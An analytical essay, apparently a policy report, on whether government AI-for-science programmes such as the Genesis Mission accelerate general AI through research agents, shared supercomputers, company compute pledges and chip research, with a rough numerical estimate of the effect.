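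OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of attempts to write inference code, which runs finished models.

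Google DeepMind's account is less consistent. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), it reported no significant speed-up in October, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed in between, or the two statements may use different standards.

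Even on the cautious figures, companies have working research agents, the code those agents need to improve, and strong reasons to use them. Faster company research also shrinks any lead a public programme might create. Suppose a Genesis team invents a technique that companies would have taken six months to find at their old pace. Companies working twice as fast would find it in three months, so the spillover would be half as large.

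In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the pace to rise further and predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. The comparison with mathematics works well for AI research whose results are quick to check. After OpenAI's agents had produced the Navier–Stokes proof, formalising it and checking it by computer took only 17 more hours. A faster kernel is just as easy to test. But testing a new training method is more like running a slow laboratory experiment, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks and a great many chips.

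Slow experiments do not seem to have stopped AI R&D from accelerating so far. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses METR's finding that there is no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. If Patel is right, further acceleration will mostly come from companies' general models, with or without public science programmes.

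### Does scientific AI need to act?

Some researchers think a science programme could avoid agents altogether. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to build "tool AI" for science, industry and healthcare instead of general AI. Tegmark (2024) argues in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that any system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve itself. On this view, avoiding automated AI research requires keeping systems from becoming that general.

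*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more detailed design for a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data. Another uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. A chemist could ask which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, then decide whether to run it.

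A system without goals could still speed up AI research, because a machine-learning engineer could ask it which training method is likely to work best. The lack of goals addresses the danger of the system pursuing its own aims, which is a separate problem from spillover.

Gwern Branwen (2016) makes the main objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that competition will favour agents, because a system that chooses its own data and experiments will learn faster than one that waits for people to choose. Suppose a robot can test a chemical mixture in an hour. If a scientist approves the next mixture once a day, the laboratory tests one mixture a day instead of 24. The scientist could approve 24 at once, but then the later choices could not use the earlier results.

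This is a strong argument for having an agent use results to choose the next experiment, but not for making the agent general. Software that can only adjust the temperature and acidity of a mineral-separation process is an agent in a limited sense, and it cannot train a language model. A general agent is more tempting, though, because it takes less work to set up for each new experiment.

Lawrence Livermore's slides recommend limiting an agent's autonomy according to risk. An agent that controls scarce or dangerous equipment should follow a fixed procedure, with minimal access and a way to shut it off. An agent that reads papers, writes code or suggests hypotheses should have at least a log, a spending cap and a list of permitted tools, but human review is optional. These are also the tasks an AI researcher would most want to give to an agent.

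## Shared computers, money and chips

A science programme could keep its models narrow and supervise its agents closely, and still advance general AI through what it pays for. The argument has three steps:

1. Science programmes use the same processors as AI companies.
2. Some of that capacity, or the demand for it, serves general AI.
3. General AI therefore advances sooner.

The first premise is mostly true. Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, runs on AMD's MI355X chip. Anthropic uses the same chip for its Claude models, according to a Korean news report by 황 (2026), *AMD, 앤트로픽과 2GW AI 인프라 구축⋯美 슈퍼컴퓨터 시장도 확대*. An Nvidia vice president, Ian Buck, said that another Genesis machine, Equinox, uses "the same GPU, the same software" as commercial AI, as gentic.news reports. (GPUs are the chips that do most of the work in training AI.)

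Discovery, a later machine at Oak Ridge, is a partial exception. It will use a variant of AMD's AI chips that keeps some features of traditional supercomputing, according to The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). Physical simulations usually need very precise arithmetic, which AI training mostly doesn't need, so an AI company would benefit less from Discovery's chips.

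### Who can use the machines

The Department of Energy announced these four machines with company partners in October 2025.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Main partners | Planned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Early 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | First half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | No date in the announcement |
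| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | AMD, HPE | Delivery in 2028, in use in 2029 |

Only Lux seems to be running. *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, November 2026) identifies Lux as the mission's first AI supercomputer. *Genesis Mission*, an undated page from Argonne's computing facility (ALCF), describes the Nvidia machines as still in early development.

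Lux also has the clearest terms. AMD is paying part of the cost, and OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs Lux, reserves half of the machine's time for Genesis. The other half is for paid use, which can be proprietary. AMD will use some of that time for its own development and testing, and offer some to other public or private customers. OLCF's advertised terms don't limit paid use to science, so an AI company could apparently rent time to train a general model.

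It wouldn't get much. The paid half comes to 1.75 million node-hours a year, and each node has eight chips. That equals about 1,600 chips running all year.

It is less clear who pays for what. According to a Reuters report that The Star republished, a department official said the government will host the two AMD machines, the companies will provide the equipment and capital, and both sides will share the computing power. Bloomberg Government's *AMD’s AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025) puts the total for Lux and Discovery at $1 billion in public and private money. If the companies supply most of the hardware, the government's main contribution is a site, electricity and staff. That could still help an AI company that has money for chips but no site with the power to run them.

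Solstice is much larger, and its terms are much vaguer. NVIDIA (2025) said only that the partnership would include "industry investments and use cases". The announcement gave no cost, and Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, found it unclear who was paying or where the machine would be. The announcement also did not specify how the laboratory and the companies would divide computing time, so we can't tell from it whether Nvidia or Oracle could use Solstice for their own general models.

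Public researchers could also train a general model on Solstice and Equinox, which Nvidia expects them to use to "develop and train new frontier models" for open science. Together, the two machines have an advertised speed of 2,200 exaflops, or 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 5% of that speed, they could in principle do all the arithmetic used to train Argonne's 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT in about 13 minutes, so Argonne would no longer be short of hardware.

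Computing time might still be short, because many projects will want to use Solstice. If the 297 Genesis projects shared it equally, each would get about 340 chips. To train a frontier model, the department would have to give one project far more than its share, and find engineers and data to match a leading company's. Both are possible, but I don't expect either to happen unless the department plans for it.

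### What companies give and what they get

In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (prepaid computing time) to the Genesis consortium. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). That leaves about $700 million from the other eight, which include Anthropic and Google. In July, when the total was just over $800 million, the Department of Energy (2026) said the commitments included computing, cloud services, access to AI models, scientific expertise and some direct funding.

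This help goes from companies to laboratories, so it isn't spillover. It could slow progress in general-purpose AI slightly if OpenAI's credits run on chips that its own researchers would have used. The effect is probably smaller than one would expect from the dollar figures, because a credit usually costs a company less to provide than its stated value.

Companies also benefit, partly by gaining customers. Scientists who get used to a model through free credits may later pay for it. TMTPost's *Microsoft, Google, Nvidia Among 24 Companies Joining U.S. 'Genesis Mission' AI Initiative* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company wanted "more researchers to use frontier AI models alongside their existing tools".

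Companies also get regular contact with scientists. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply for Genesis funding, and Wilkinson reports that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than any other kind of organisation. Through these teams, companies can find out where their models fail on difficult, unpublished problems.

The scientists' corrections might be worth more than their fees. If 10,000 of the roughly 40,000 technical staff at the national laboratories each wrote one detailed correction a week, they would produce about half a million a year.

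Companies' agreements with the laboratories determine whether they could train on this material. *White House Orders AI for Science*, an early news summary, said the mission would share American data and resources with top AI companies. But sharing data for a joint project doesn't necessarily allow a company to train its next general model on it. A 2026 Department of Energy slide deck assigns one team to write intellectual-property language for "lightweight agreements" with industry, which suggests the department was still working out standard terms.

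AI companies commonly promise not to train on business customers' data by default, and a nuclear laboratory has good reasons to insist on at least that. Such a promise would block the most direct spillover, but a company could still notice that its model is bad at, say, reading accelerator logs, and pay other people to write similar problems. That would be a real benefit, though a company with many other scientific customers would probably find the same weaknesses before long.

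### Competition for chips and power

Genesis's machines are large for a public programme but small compared with what AI companies are buying. Solstice would use 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. In July 2026, Anthropic and AMD agreed to install up to 2 gigawatts of computing, ten times as much as Solstice. Installation of the first gigawatt is due to start in the first half of 2027.

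AMD plans to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, ten times its pledge to Genesis and about as much as all the federal agencies together have committed to the mission. The agencies' total is at most about 5% of what industry is investing in new AI data centres.

Some people might conclude that science programmes slow general AI down. If AMD and Nvidia can already sell every chip they make, each chip that goes to Solstice leaves one fewer for AI companies. AMD has other buyers besides Anthropic. *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Microsoft is taking large clusters of AMD processors. Similarly, 200 megawatts for fusion and materials research could otherwise supply a commercial data centre.

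I think this is right in the short run, when factories and power stations can't expand much. It becomes less true over several years, because suppliers respond to orders by building more capacity. The companies also keep part of Lux's computing time, so they don't lose all use of its chips. A laboratory may also have a power connection that no company could have used, so a machine there would take chips from AI companies but not electricity.

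The demand argument in the second premise, that government orders would lead to more chip factories, holds only if suppliers are unsure of finding enough customers. AMD has gigawatt contracts from AI companies, so it has little need for a laboratory order to justify expanding.

### A rough estimate

A simple formula combines these effects:

$$\text{change in pace}=\big(1+s(a-d)\big)^{\varepsilon}-1$$

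Here *s* is the programme's compute as a share of the compute that frontier companies use. *a* is the share of the programme's compute that aids general AI, and *d* is the share that companies would otherwise have used for general AI. The elasticity, *ε*, measures how strongly progress responds to compute. If *ε* is 0.5, then 1% more compute makes progress about 0.5% faster.

Suppose the programme has 5% as much compute as the frontier, a fifth of that compute aids general AI, and the programme takes nothing from companies. General AI would then get the equivalent of 1% more compute, and progress would speed up by about 0.5%. A year's progress would arrive a little less than two days early.

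| Case | *s* | *a* | *d* | *ε* | Change in pace | A year's progress arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 20% | 0% | 0.5 | +0.5% | 1.8 days sooner |
| Smaller programme | 1% | 20% | 0% | 0.5 | +0.1% | 0.4 days sooner |
| Half aids general AI | 5% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | +1.2% | 4.5 days sooner |
| Large programme, strong effect | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.8 | +4.0% | 14 days sooner |
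| Half the chips come from companies | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.5 | -0.8% | 2.8 days later |

All these inputs are guesses, and the elasticity is especially uncertain. But 5% is probably generous for Genesis, given that Solstice would use a tenth of the power in one company's contract with one chipmaker. Only quite extreme assumptions produce an effect of more than a couple of weeks a year.

The programme speeds up general AI if *a* is larger than *d* and slows it down if *a* is smaller. For example, if a fifth of the programme's compute aids general AI, but companies would have used more than a fifth of it for that purpose, the programme slows general AI down. This is plausible because chips seem to be scarce.

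### When better computing is the scientific goal

The estimate leaves out research that improves computing for everyone. Two of the 17 scientific topics in the Genesis call for projects, microelectronics and data centres, cover things AI companies need. People who support Genesis because they expect it not to advance general-purpose AI should probably worry most about these two topics.

A third topic, the electricity grid, could matter nearly as much. The department wants to use AI to make decisions about grid planning, connections and operation 20 to 100 times faster. One project, GridFM 2.0, aims to simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. Faster decisions would help factories and housing as well as data centres, but AI companies need power especially urgently.

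Faster decisions shorten only part of the wait, though. Suppose connecting a data centre takes one year of studies and three years of construction. Making the studies 20 times faster would save a little over 11 months. Making them 100 times faster would save less than one additional month, and construction would still take three years.

Microelectronics could have the largest effect, because a better chip design can spread to every company's machines. Genesis already has two microelectronics projects under way, the Autonomous Microelectronics Consortium and one on "codesign" (developing hardware and software together).

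Suppose one of them finds how to get 10% more computing from the same power and money, and the improvement reaches AI companies' machines in 2032 instead of 2034. With an elasticity of 0.5, general AI would advance about 5% faster for those two years and end up about five weeks ahead. That is far more than the two days a year from the programme's own machines in the starting case.

Any one project is unlikely to produce such a result. A second-phase Genesis award is normally at most $15 million over three years, while the big chipmakers spend billions of dollars a year on research. If the chance of success were 5%, the expected gain would be about two days in total.

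The lead may also be shorter than two years. Chipmakers can use AI to speed up their design work, and AMD plans to use Claude across its engineering teams. If AI lets them reach the same improvement in 2033, the lead would shrink to one year and the gain to about two and a half weeks.
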